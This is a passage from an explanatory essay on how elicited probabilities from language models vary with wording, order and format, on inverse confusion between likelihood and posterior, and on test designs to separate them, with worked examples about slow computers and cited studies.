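Every extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1, so the long description scores 56 times lower than the short one. The drop is the same under both explanations, so the ratio of their scores is still 3 and the two descriptions are likelihood equivalent. In practice, the probabilities of the later tokens would also depend on the explanation, and the ratio would change.

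The usual correction for length is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* calculates its inverse, perplexity, alongside the raw score. In the example, the correction makes the long description look more probable than the short one given a failed fan. It also cuts the ratio to 1.2, so the strength of the evidence now depends on the length of its description.

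The corrected scores aren't probabilities either, because they can add up to more than 1. In a language with two words, each always having a probability of 0.5, the four two-word sentences have probabilities of 0.25 each, which add up to 1. The geometric mean of the word probabilities is 0.5 for each sentence, and these means add up to 2.

Dixon estimates a probability by adding up the scores of phrases with the same meaning. This total can vary less than the individual scores when the prompt is reworded. In one of his examples, rewording the prompt changes "urgent review" from 0.45 to 0.20 and "immediate escalation" from 0.15 to 0.40, but the total stays at 0.60. However, rewording can change the total too.

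*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) separately requires that a model's confidence be the same for equivalent questions and for equivalent answers to one question. With string scores, the explanation is part of the question and the observation is the answer, so a method could meet one requirement and fail the other. With stated probabilities, the explanation and the observation are both part of the question.

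### The same question in separate conversations

Asking for a stated probability removes the penalty for length, but the wording can still matter. Filbry and colleagues tested this with forecasting questions about politics, business and technology. They checked three rules, with ten scenarios for each. These are answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro in separate conversations:

| Rule | Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
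|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same event has the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027? | 3% | Death toll to reach four figures? | 10% |
| A broader event is at least as probable | Russia to control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? | 60% | At least 75%? | 80% |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | China to blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | China not to do so? | 88% |

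These are typical of the separate conversations, where the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini's answers broke the rule in 10 per cent of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B's in one in 30.

The first figure probably overstates the effect of wording. The researchers counted any difference as a violation, however small, and don't report how large the differences were. They also sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model might have given different numbers to the same question asked twice. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already found that GPT-4 and three other models varied in their answers to a repeated prompt. The variation was greatest for answers near 0.5. In one supposedly equivalent pair, one question is whether courts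 will "block" a set of postal voting rules and the other is whether they will "strike down" the rules, but a court can block rules temporarily without striking them down.

Still, 3 per cent and 10 per cent are far apart for the same event. The new wording also had no consistent effect, since Gemma's answer to the same pair fell from 20 to 10 per cent. Adjusting all answers to the "four figures" version in one direction therefore wouldn't correct for the effect of wording.

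This matters for likelihoods because researchers usually collect them one prompt at a time. In BED-LLM, the 20 Questions player, each prompt covers one animal and one question, so its likelihoods come from the setting in which Filbry's models were least coherent. If rewording a question can raise a likelihood from 0.03 to 0.10, it can change the odds by a factor of 3.3, which is more than a failed fan changes them in the slow computer example.

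### Stable averages and unstable estimates

Nafar and colleagues found something more reassuring when they varied their prompts for the eighty Bayesian networks. They tried asking for the number without any reasoning, and they tried adding an overview of the network's structure and purpose. Neither change affected the aggregate results. But the researchers left the wording of the events alone in these tests, and an average over eighty networks can hide large changes in single estimates, as in this invented example:

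| | Truth | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, if the fan has failed | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Slow, if the fan works | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average error | | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 2 | 4 |

A study that reported only the average error would show no difference between the templates. But combining five independent observations of this strength would give a ratio of 32 with template A and 1,024 with template B, when the correct ratio is 243.

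*Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in how models revise their probabilities. The estimated coefficients varied with how the researchers asked, but the general relationship between the log ratios persisted.

Few studies directly measure how much a single likelihood changes when the question is paraphrased. The closest is an experiment by Dixon, which measures posteriors instead. He gave GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini 24 artificial financial scenarios, presenting each one twice in each wording. After a paraphrase, the probabilities stayed within a preset margin in 93.8 per cent of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 100 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

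Dixon also added an irrelevant administrative sentence to 12 of the scenarios. On average, this shifted 0.047 of the probability from one answer to another for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.072 for GPT-4o-mini. Replacing a piece of evidence with a contradictory one shifted 0.174 and 0.258, respectively. For both models, the irrelevant sentence had more than a quarter of the effect of a contradiction. The samples were small, and both models are now old.

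### The order of the evidence

Reordering the prompt had a larger effect than paraphrasing it in Dixon's experiment. When he put the evidence before the definitions of the possible answers, without changing the information in the prompt, the share of cases within the margin fell to 70.8 and 81.3 per cent.

The order of the observations themselves can matter too. By the rules of probability,

P(slow, noisy|H) = P(slow|H) × P(noisy|slow, H) = P(noisy|H) × P(slow|noisy, H)

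Suppose a model is told that a fan has failed and estimates the probability of "slow" at 0.90, then the probability of "noisy" given "slow" at 0.60. The probability of both is then 0.54. Asked in the other order, the model gives 0.60 for "noisy" and 0.70 for "slow" given "noisy", so the probability of both is 0.42. The two results should be equal, so we can tell without any data that at least one of the four estimates is wrong.

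*Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares language models with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown curve from a few points. A language model's predictions could change with the order in which it received the points, whereas the Gaussian process always reached the same final state from the same points. Igoe and colleagues also found order effects when they gave models biological results one at a time, so the problem persists in models newer than those of 2024.

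Asking about each observation in a separate prompt prevents order effects, but it brings back the inconsistency between conversations. It also means treating the observations as independent given the explanation, which is wrong for observations such as five complaints about the same slow morning.

### Reading the probability in different ways

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of measuring what a model expects from dice, coins and random choices. The "stated answer" is the model's reply to a multiple-choice question, such as how probable it is that a fair die lands on 2. The "revealed belief" is the probability the model gives each possible number when it continues a text ending "The die lands on face". Both methods measure a likelihood, with the fair die as the explanation.

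The stated answers for a single die were almost always right, especially in large models. The revealed beliefs were uneven and usually favoured the first option, face 1 on a die or "A" in a list. The models also preferred "Left" to "Right" when the text said both were equally probable, and changing the order of the two words didn't remove the preference. Further training on instructions didn't improve the revealed beliefs.

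Mentioning an earlier roll made the estimates less accurate, even with a statement in the text that it had no bearing on the next one. For the base version of Llama-3-70B, the largest error on any face of a single die averaged 0.11 without the earlier roll and 0.25 with it. Including earlier observations in a likelihood prompt may therefore make the estimates worse.

But the revealed beliefs were often better when the text gave partial information about the result. When it said that a roll was even and greater than 2, ten of the eleven models stated the wrong answer at least 95 per cent of the time, while the revealed beliefs of eight models were within 0.12 of the correct probability for every face. The stated answers may have been so good for an ordinary die because textbooks often give the answer "one in six", and they got worse when the question required a further step. Current models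 would probably answer all of these questions correctly, but the results still show that one model can give two quite different likelihoods for the same event.

A more recent test, based on the rules of probability, found the same. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For example, the labels might be that one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label X, they asked separately about "X", "not X" and "either Y or Z", where Y and Z are the other two labels. Finally, they asked the model to pick one of the three. They tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, without letting it reason first, and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

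| | Jev | Qwen, answer probability | Qwen, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of "X" plus "not X" from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average direction | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with "no" to both, out of 480 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen's two sets of probabilities err in opposite directions, so the incoherence comes partly from the method used to read them. The largest errors were in its answer probabilities for whether one sentence implies another. On average, it gave "the label is entailment" a probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" 0.42. The second wording therefore implies that the probability of entailment is 0.58, not 0.11.

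Li and colleagues also repeated identical questions, which Filbry's team did not report doing. Random variation alone would have produced an error of about 0.013 for Jev and 0.006 for Qwen's answer probabilities, so it does not explain most of the incoherence. Some of the incoherence may still be a response to wording rather than logic. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event here, yet Jev's probabilities for the two differed by 0.060 on average and Qwen's by 0.106.

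A model that does well on pairs can also do badly on larger sets. When the researchers asked about Jev's three labels separately, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Rounding can also make a model's estimates look steadier than they are. Qwen answered either 0.05 or 0.95 70 per cent of the time, so a small change in its estimate would usually leave the stated probability the same and occasionally make it jump.

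The requested answer format can also change the probability. Jhang asked models either for one probability or for five possible values with weights, from which he calculated a weighted average. Asking for five values reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale in all 15 set-ups, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. This would help with likelihoods, since a probability of zero permanently rules out an explanation. But in most set-ups the models also responded less to new information, by up to 13.7 points.

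### Averaging, one conversation, or a fixed template

One way to handle inconsistent answers is to ask the question in several ways and average the results. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) bases its average on betting. It finds the single probability that would give a trader who replaced the inconsistent answers with it the same profit whether or not the event occurs. With two wordings, this is the same as averaging the log odds. For Gemini's answers of 3 and 10 per cent, this gives 5.5 per cent, while a simple average gives 6.5.

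Chlon, Khamis and Sheaib (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, show why averaging helps with order effects. They measure predictions by the logarithmic penalty used in training, and prove that

average excess penalty of one order = excess penalty of the averaged prediction + gain from averaging

Averaging the predictions never gives a higher log penalty than the average of their separate penalties. Suppose two orders of the same evidence give an event probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60. If the event happens, the separate penalties are 0.11 and 0.51, which average 0.31, while the averaged prediction of 0.75 has a penalty of 0.29. If it doesn't happen, the separate penalties average 1.61, and the averaged prediction's penalty is 1.39. The averaged prediction may do worse than the better of the two orders, but nobody knows in advance which order will be better.

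Averaging across wordings can't remove an error they all share. If a model treats working fans and slow computers as incompatible, twenty paraphrases will all give low likelihoods. Repeating one prompt reduces the error even less. In Dixon's main experiment, variation between repeats made up only 1.8 per cent of the squared error for one model and 0.7 per cent for the other.

Inconsistent answers can also be reconciled in more than one way. Gemini gave 35 per cent for a blockade of Taiwan and 88 per cent for no blockade. Dividing each by their total gives a 28 per cent probability of a blockade, but averaging the log odds of 35 per cent and 12 per cent, the probability of a blockade implied by the second answer, gives 21 per cent. Both results are coherent, so coherence can't be used to choose between them.

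Filbry and colleagues' results suggest another fix, which is to ask for all the likelihoods in one conversation so that the model can make its later answers agree with its earlier ones. But the later answers may just copy the first. If the question about "four figures" had come first, Gemini might have given 10 per cent to both versions instead of 3, and it would have passed the test either way. With many explanations, the first one could affect the answers for all the others.

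Showing a model the questions together may not be enough to reduce its error. Jev accepts several questions in one request, but its error stayed at 0.064 when Li and colleagues sent all ten questions about a text together. In the eighty-network study, most models became less accurate when they had to give a whole distribution in a single request.

The simplest fix is to use one template for every explanation. This makes the results repeatable, and if the template multiplies every likelihood by the same factor, that factor cancels when the likelihoods are compared. But a template may shift the odds rather than the probabilities by a constant factor. If it halves the odds of a slow computer under both explanations, 0.90 becomes 0.82 and 0.30 becomes 0.18, so the likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 4.6. A template also can't standardise the explanations themselves, which have to differ. And using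 only one template hides the problem, because disagreements between answers only show up when a second wording is tried.

It therefore makes sense to test a template on cases with known frequencies, and to try a few other wordings when the conclusion is close. If the prior odds of an explanation are 1 to 3, a likelihood ratio of 2 gives a posterior of 0.40 and a ratio of 4 gives 0.57. The choice between the two templates in the invented example would then determine whether the explanation is judged more likely true than false.

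## Whether the model reports the likelihood or the posterior

A language model can give a steady answer that responds to the explanation but reports the posterior instead of the likelihood. For the slow computer, the likelihood is 0.90 and the posterior is 0.03. The questions for these two probabilities are worded almost identically, and a model that mixes them up (inverse confusion) gives a number that looks sensible because it correctly answers the other question.

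### What each mistake does to a ranking

Suppose that three faults can slow down the 1,000 computers in the original example, and that no computer has more than one of them:

| Explanation | Computers with the fault | Slow ones among them | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed fan | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.029 |
| Full disk | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.098 |
| Update running in the background | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.082 |

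The other 242 slow computers have other problems. Of the three explanations, a full disk is the most probable.

If the model reports a likelihood when the user wants a posterior, the answer leaves out the prior. This omission favors rare explanations the most. The failed fan, for example, ranks first at 0.90, although it is the least probable of the three explanations.

The opposite mistake counts the prior twice. If the user multiplies the prior by a supposed likelihood that is really a posterior, the result is

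P(H) × P(H|E) = P(H)² × P(E|H) / P(E)

The background update now scores 0.10 × 0.082 = 0.0082, the full disk 0.0049 and the failed fan 0.0003. The update ranks first only because updates are common.

Double counting the prior causes larger errors as evidence accumulates, because the prior is counted again with every observation. Suppose a technician makes five independent observations, each three times as probable with a failed fan as with a working one. The odds of a failed fan should rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of 0.71. But if the model answers every likelihood question with a posterior, it gives 0.03 for the failed fan and 0.97 for the working one each time. The likelihood ratio for each observation is then about 1/33 instead of 3, and the final odds are about one to four billion.

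If all the explanations start out equally probable, neither mistake changes their ranking, because the posteriors are proportional to the likelihoods. A game like 20 Questions in which every animal is equally likely at the start is therefore a poor test for inverse confusion.

### The inverse fallacy in people

Psychologists studied this mistake in people long before language models existed. *The inverse fallacy and quantum formalism* (Franco, 2007) reviews the evidence and gives the example of a disease that affects 5 per cent of people. A symptom appears in 85 per cent of those who have the disease and 25 per cent of those who don't. The probability that someone with the symptom has the disease is 0.15, but a person who commits the inverse fallacy says 0.85. Franco also cites a 1982 study by Eddy, in which about 95 per cent of the physicians surveyed made this mistake about breast cancer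 and positive mammograms.

In court, mistaking the likelihood for the posterior is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Teaching material from the Open University describes *R v Deen*, in which a DNA expert put the probability of a match at 1 in 3 million, then gave the same figure for the probability that the DNA came from someone other than Deen. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because of this error. The two probabilities can be very different. If 3 million other men could have left the DNA and there was no other evidence, about one of them would match by chance, so the probability that it came from someone other than Deen would be about a half.

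The inverse fallacy resembles base-rate neglect, the error of ignoring the prior. Franco reports that researchers disagree about which causes the other. In a 1995 experiment by Wolfe, people trained to tell P(E|H) from P(H|E) were less likely to neglect base rates than a control group. This suggests that confusing the two quantities causes at least some of the neglect, though the training may also have made people more careful in general.

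The best-known problem about base rates can't separate inverse confusion from ignoring the prior, because both mistakes give the same answer. In a city where 15 per cent of cabs are blue and the rest are green, a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time identifies a cab as blue. The correct probability that it was blue is 0.41. Someone who confuses the conditional probabilities says 0.80. Someone who treats the two colours as equally common also says 0.80, because 0.80/(0.80 + 0.20) is 0.80. The two mistakes give different answers only when the two likelihoods don't sum to one. In the disease example, inverse confusion gives 0.85 and ignoring the prior gives 0.77. For the slow computer, the figures are 0.90 and 0.75.

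### Bayes' rule and resemblance

Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that the models of that year judged probability in two ways. They either followed Bayes' rule or judged how much a person resembled a typical member of a group and reported that as the probability.

The prompts gave the models less and less of the information that Bayes' rule needs. When a prompt contained all the numbers, the strongest models did very well. They were right 96 per cent of the time on a version of the cab problem about an attacker's height, while fewer than 35 per cent of people get such problems right.

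The second test supplied only the prior. The prompt described Jason, drawn at random from 100 professors, and asked for the probability that he was a computer scientist. In one version 75 of the professors were computer scientists, and in the other 25 were. The prior odds are 3 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, so whatever the description says about Jason, the posterior odds should differ by a factor of 9. These are GPT-4o's average answers:

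| Description of Jason | 75 computer scientists | 25 computer scientists | Ratio of posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that hints at his field | 0.75 | 0.25 | 9 |
| Enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.25 |
| Imaginative and not very technical | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Enjoys coding, and the prompt says "compute" | 0.95 | 0.67 | 9.98 |

GPT-4o used the prior correctly when the description was uninformative, but almost ignored it when the description suggested a computer scientist. If 0.78 was right for the first group, it should have answered 0.28 for the second. The other five models behaved similarly, with ratios between 1.0 and 2.6 for the two informative descriptions.

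GPT-4o went back to using Bayes' rule after small changes to the prompt (last row). When Li and Rui changed "indicate your probability" to "compute your probability", it began to calculate step by step. Changing "probability" to "posterior" also worked.

In the third test, the models had to supply every number themselves. The prompt described Adam, a quiet graduate student who loves animals and is curious about plants. Li and Rui asked separately how common students of agricultural and veterinary science were, how probable the description was with and without that field, how probable the field was given the description, and how much Adam resembled a typical student in it. The fifth column applies Bayes' rule to each model's own numbers:

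| Model | Prior | Likelihood | Likelihood for other fields | Posterior by Bayes' rule | Stated posterior | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

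For four of the five models, the stated posterior was close to the likelihood and far from what Bayes' rule gives. Across fields and versions of the question, the correlation between likelihood and posterior was at least 0.90 for every model, and so was the correlation between likelihood and resemblance. This looks like inverse confusion, which is mistaking one conditional probability for the other, but the models may instead have answered all three questions by judging resemblance.

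The likelihoods in this test are also doubtful because of how Li and Rui asked for them. The prompt asks for the probability that the sketch "was about Adam, if Adam was enrolled in that field", not how often students in the field fit the sketch. A model could reasonably give a high number whatever the field, which would explain why the likelihood hardly changed when Adam was in another field, even though a love of animals is surely evidence for veterinary science. If the true likelihood ratio were 10, the posterior would be 0.17 instead of 0.02. But GPT-4o's answer of 0.44 would require a ratio of about 39, and Claude's 0.70 would require 114, so the stated posteriors still look much too high.

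Getting GPT-4o to use Bayes' rule was harder here than in Jason's case. Asking for "the posterior conditional probability" raised its answer to 0.75, and asking it to compute that probability gave 0.74. Naming Bayes' rule lowered the answer only to 0.61. When Li and Rui told it to estimate the prior and both likelihoods first and then combine them, the answer fell to 0.26. That was still higher than the model's own estimates implied, partly because its estimate of the prior was now 10 to 30 per cent, compared with 2 to 4 per cent when it was asked about the prior alone.

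Li and Rui suggest that the two modes come from different parts of training. Training includes many worked probability problems, so a prompt that resembles one triggers the calculation. It also includes pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which reward picking out distinctive features and contain no information about how common anything is. The experiments didn't test this conjecture.

### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

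Newer models can do the calculation when they have the numbers and room to reason, as Filbry and colleagues found with their invented proteins. But some early reasoning models made mistakes on problems about witnesses. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) describes a puzzle in which a hidden card is near a cat 90 per cent of the time, but the cat reports that the card is far away. OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned for 2,039 words and wrongly concluded that the card must be far away because the cat was unlikely to be lying. It mistook the witness's reliability for the probability that the statement was true, as people do with the cab problem. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 got the puzzle right once and wrong once, with bad reasoning both times. A single puzzle is only anecdotal evidence, and it can't distinguish inverse confusion from neglect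 of the prior.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* provides better evidence. After learning that someone had performed surgery, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave high posteriors that the person was a doctor. Most doctors don't perform surgery, but nearly everyone who does is a doctor, so the likelihood is much lower than the posterior. The models' high answers therefore suggest that they weren't reporting the likelihood.

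However, each session was one continuous conversation, and the order of the questions affected Claude's posteriors. When the researchers asked for the likelihoods first, all 210 of Claude's posteriors were exactly 1.00. When they asked for the likelihoods last, the median posterior was 0.95. Claude nearly always gave nurses a likelihood of zero, so 1.00 was the coherent answer. Giving the likelihoods first therefore made Claude more coherent, but it also committed Claude to a certainty that the facts may not justify.

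Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite nearly always summed to one, while people's often don't. This is less direct evidence about whether a model confuses the likelihood with the posterior, because a model that gives 0.90 for both can pass that test if it gives 0.10 for both opposites.

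Warning a model about the confusion may not prevent it. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that warned three models against common biases. The warnings made the models much less prone to choosing the first option in a list, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on a group of judgment biases that includes base-rate neglect, anchoring and sunk costs. The effect on base-rate neglect alone could be different. For now, asking for a specific calculation looks more promising than a general warning.

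### Asking for all five quantities

In the BASIL study, Atwell and colleagues put each part of Bayes' rule in a separate question. For an argument between two Wikipedia editors, the questions would be roughly these:

| Quantity | Question |
|---|---|
| Prior | How probable is it that the conversation will end in a personal attack? |
| Evidence | How probable is it that one editor will accuse the other of sabotage? |
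| Likelihood | Suppose we know that the conversation ends in a personal attack. How probable is the accusation? |
| Alternative likelihood | Suppose we know that it doesn't end in one. How probable is the accusation? |
| Posterior | Suppose we know that the accusation happens. How probable is a personal attack? |

The words "suppose we know" make clear what the model should take as given. To check the stated posterior against Bayes' rule, Atwell and colleagues calculate the probability of the evidence from the other answers instead of using the model's own estimate of it.

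The stated and calculated posteriors were far apart in all six models, on questions about how conversations end, whether actions are moral and whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country. The root-mean-square gap, which gives large misses extra weight, ranged from 0.197 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.454 for Mistral 7B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.269. Some of the gap may come from extreme answers, since 16.7 per cent of the calculated posteriors put all the probability on one outcome.

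A gap of this kind doesn't show what caused it, and it detects one direction of inverse confusion much better than the other. Suppose a model gives the correct prior and likelihoods for the slow computer but states a posterior of 0.90. Bayes' rule gives 0.03, so the gap is 0.87. Now suppose it gives 0.03 as the likelihood and gets everything else right. The calculated posterior is 0.001 and the stated one is 0.03, so the gap is only about 0.03, smaller than the average for any model in the study. But the odds differ by a factor of 30, so comparing log odds would be a better way to catch a prior that has been counted twice.

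The questions about countries would be especially useful for checking this. In these questions, the explanation is that a behaviour is acceptable, and the evidence is the country where it takes place. The posterior might be 0.90, but the likelihood, which is the probability that an acceptable act took place in Peru, for example, should be a few per cent at most. A model that answered 0.90 to both questions would be easy to spot from its likelihoods alone.

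A stated posterior can also reflect the user's opinion, which belongs in neither the prior nor the likelihood. When the prompt said "I believe" that the outcome would occur, the models raised its odds, by a factor of about 1.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.2 for the smallest Llama model. The larger factor is as much as a slow morning should raise the odds of a failed fan. If a model had already updated too far, the user's opinion usually moved it further from the calculated posterior, but if it had updated too little, the opinion happened to move it closer.

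Atwell and colleagues also tested a correction for models with inaccurate priors:

corrected posterior odds = stated posterior odds × corrected prior odds / stated prior odds

Suppose a model puts the prior for a failed fan at 0.05 and the posterior at 0.14. The prior odds are 1 to 19 and the posterior odds are about 3 to 19, so the implied likelihood ratio is about 3. With the correct prior of 0.01, the formula gives posterior odds of about 3 to 99, as it should. Correcting both the prior and the posterior reduced the gap in the study, while correcting only the prior made it larger. The formula works only if the stated posterior includes the prior exactly once. If the model had reported a likelihood of 0.90 as the posterior, the correction would have produced a posterior of 0.63.

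### Reversed facts

Models may instead give inconsistent probabilities because they learn facts in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A". A model might likewise learn that failed fans make computers slow without learning that a slow computer may have a failed fan.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) compared the forecasts of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Strong violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to one fell from 52.6 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 10.9 per cent with GPT-4. Strong violations of Bayes' rule fell only from 68.6 to 58.8 per cent, and the team attributed this lack of progress to the reversal curse.

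Imran and colleagues disagree that the reversal curse was the obstacle. Their coherence coefficient also requires the model to go in both directions, from Jane Austen to "social observers" and back, yet larger models scored better on the coefficient. They argue that this shouldn't have happened if the curse were the obstacle, and suspect that the earlier study's error-based measure was at fault.

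This argument weakens the reversal explanation but doesn't refute it. A correlation can rise with size even if models can still use many individual facts in only one direction, and about a quarter of the updates in Imran's larger models still went the wrong way. The two teams also tested different things, since one asked chat models for forecasts and the other read token probabilities from base models. It is also unclear why measurement errors would hide progress on Bayes' rule but not on opposites. One possible reason is that a check of Bayes' rule combines more answers, any of which could contain an error.

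In the tests with invented proteins, the prompt gave the models every probability they needed, so they had no learned facts to reverse. Without reasoning, their posteriors were still far from correct, so failure to reverse learned facts can't be the only cause of Bayesian inconsistency. An experiment could isolate the effect of this failure by teaching a model invented faults and symptoms in one direction during training, and then putting the same facts in the prompt instead. Any inconsistency that disappeared when the facts were in the prompt would probably be due to the reversal curse.

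The reversal curse should also produce different answers from inverse confusion. A model that can't infer the fan from slowness should give 0.90 for the likelihood and its prior, about 0.01, for the posterior, whereas a model with inverse confusion gives the same number for both.

### "Does this explanation fit?"

Sometimes the user causes the confusion by asking a question with more than one meaning:

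| Question | What it asks for | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| If the fan has failed, how probable is it that the computer is slow? | Likelihood | 0.90 |
| The computer is slow. How probable is it that the fan has failed? | Posterior | 0.03 |
| How probable is it that a failed fan is why the computer is slow? | Probability that the fan is the cause | About 0.02 |
| How well does a failed fan fit a slow computer? | Unclear | 0.90, 0.03 or a judgment of resemblance |

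The third answer is lower than the second because 3 of the 10 computers with failed fans would probably have been slow anyway. So a failed fan caused the slowness in about 6 of the 306 slow computers.

The word "fit" is the most troublesome. Filbry and colleagues use ratings of fit as posteriors in 20 Questions, which does little harm if every animal is equally probable at the start. But if people choose dogs more often than aardwolves, the dog should have the higher posterior after the answer "it has four legs". Both animals fit that answer equally well, so a model could correctly rate each likelihood as 1, and those equal ratings would be wrong as posteriors.

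Dixon points out that token probabilities describe what text is likely to come next, so reading them doesn't remove the ambiguity. The probability of "Yes" after "Does a failed fan fit?" depends partly on what people usually mean by the question.

### A test that separates the quantities

A good test uses cases in which the likelihood, the posterior and the plausibility of the observation are far apart. It also needs some cases where the likelihood is the lower of the two conditional probabilities, because otherwise a model that always gives high numbers would seem to understand likelihoods. Three examples from this subject would do for a start:

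| Explanation and observation | P(H) | P(E\|H) | P(H\|E) | P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fan has failed; the computer is slow | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| The patient has the disease; the symptom appears | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| An American was 75 or over; that person died in 2000 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.009 |

The researcher would ask for the likelihood and the posterior in separate conversations, so that the first answer can't influence the second. Each kind of mistake then produces its own pair of answers. For the slow computer, they are:

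| What the model does | Answer for the likelihood | Answer for the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Answers both correctly | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Reports the likelihood both times | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reports the posterior both times | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Treats both states of the fan as equally common | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Can't reverse what it learned | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Some of these pairs are close together, so the test needs many cases and repeated questions. It should also omit the numbers from some prompts, because Li and Rui's models went wrong mainly when they had to supply the numbers themselves.

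A second check doesn't need known frequencies. Li and Rui changed the share of computer scientists to see whether the posterior moved, as it should have. One can also change the prior to see whether the likelihood stays the same. Suppose the prompt first says that 1 in 100 of an office's computers have a failed fan, and then that half of them do, because the office bought a bad batch. The model's estimate of the probability that a computer with a failed fan is slow should stay the same, whatever that estimate is. If it rises with the number of failed fans, the prior is affecting the model's estimate of the likelihood. Likewise, in the example of the minister who resigned, the probability that an ill minister misses a vote shouldn't depend on how many ministers are ill.
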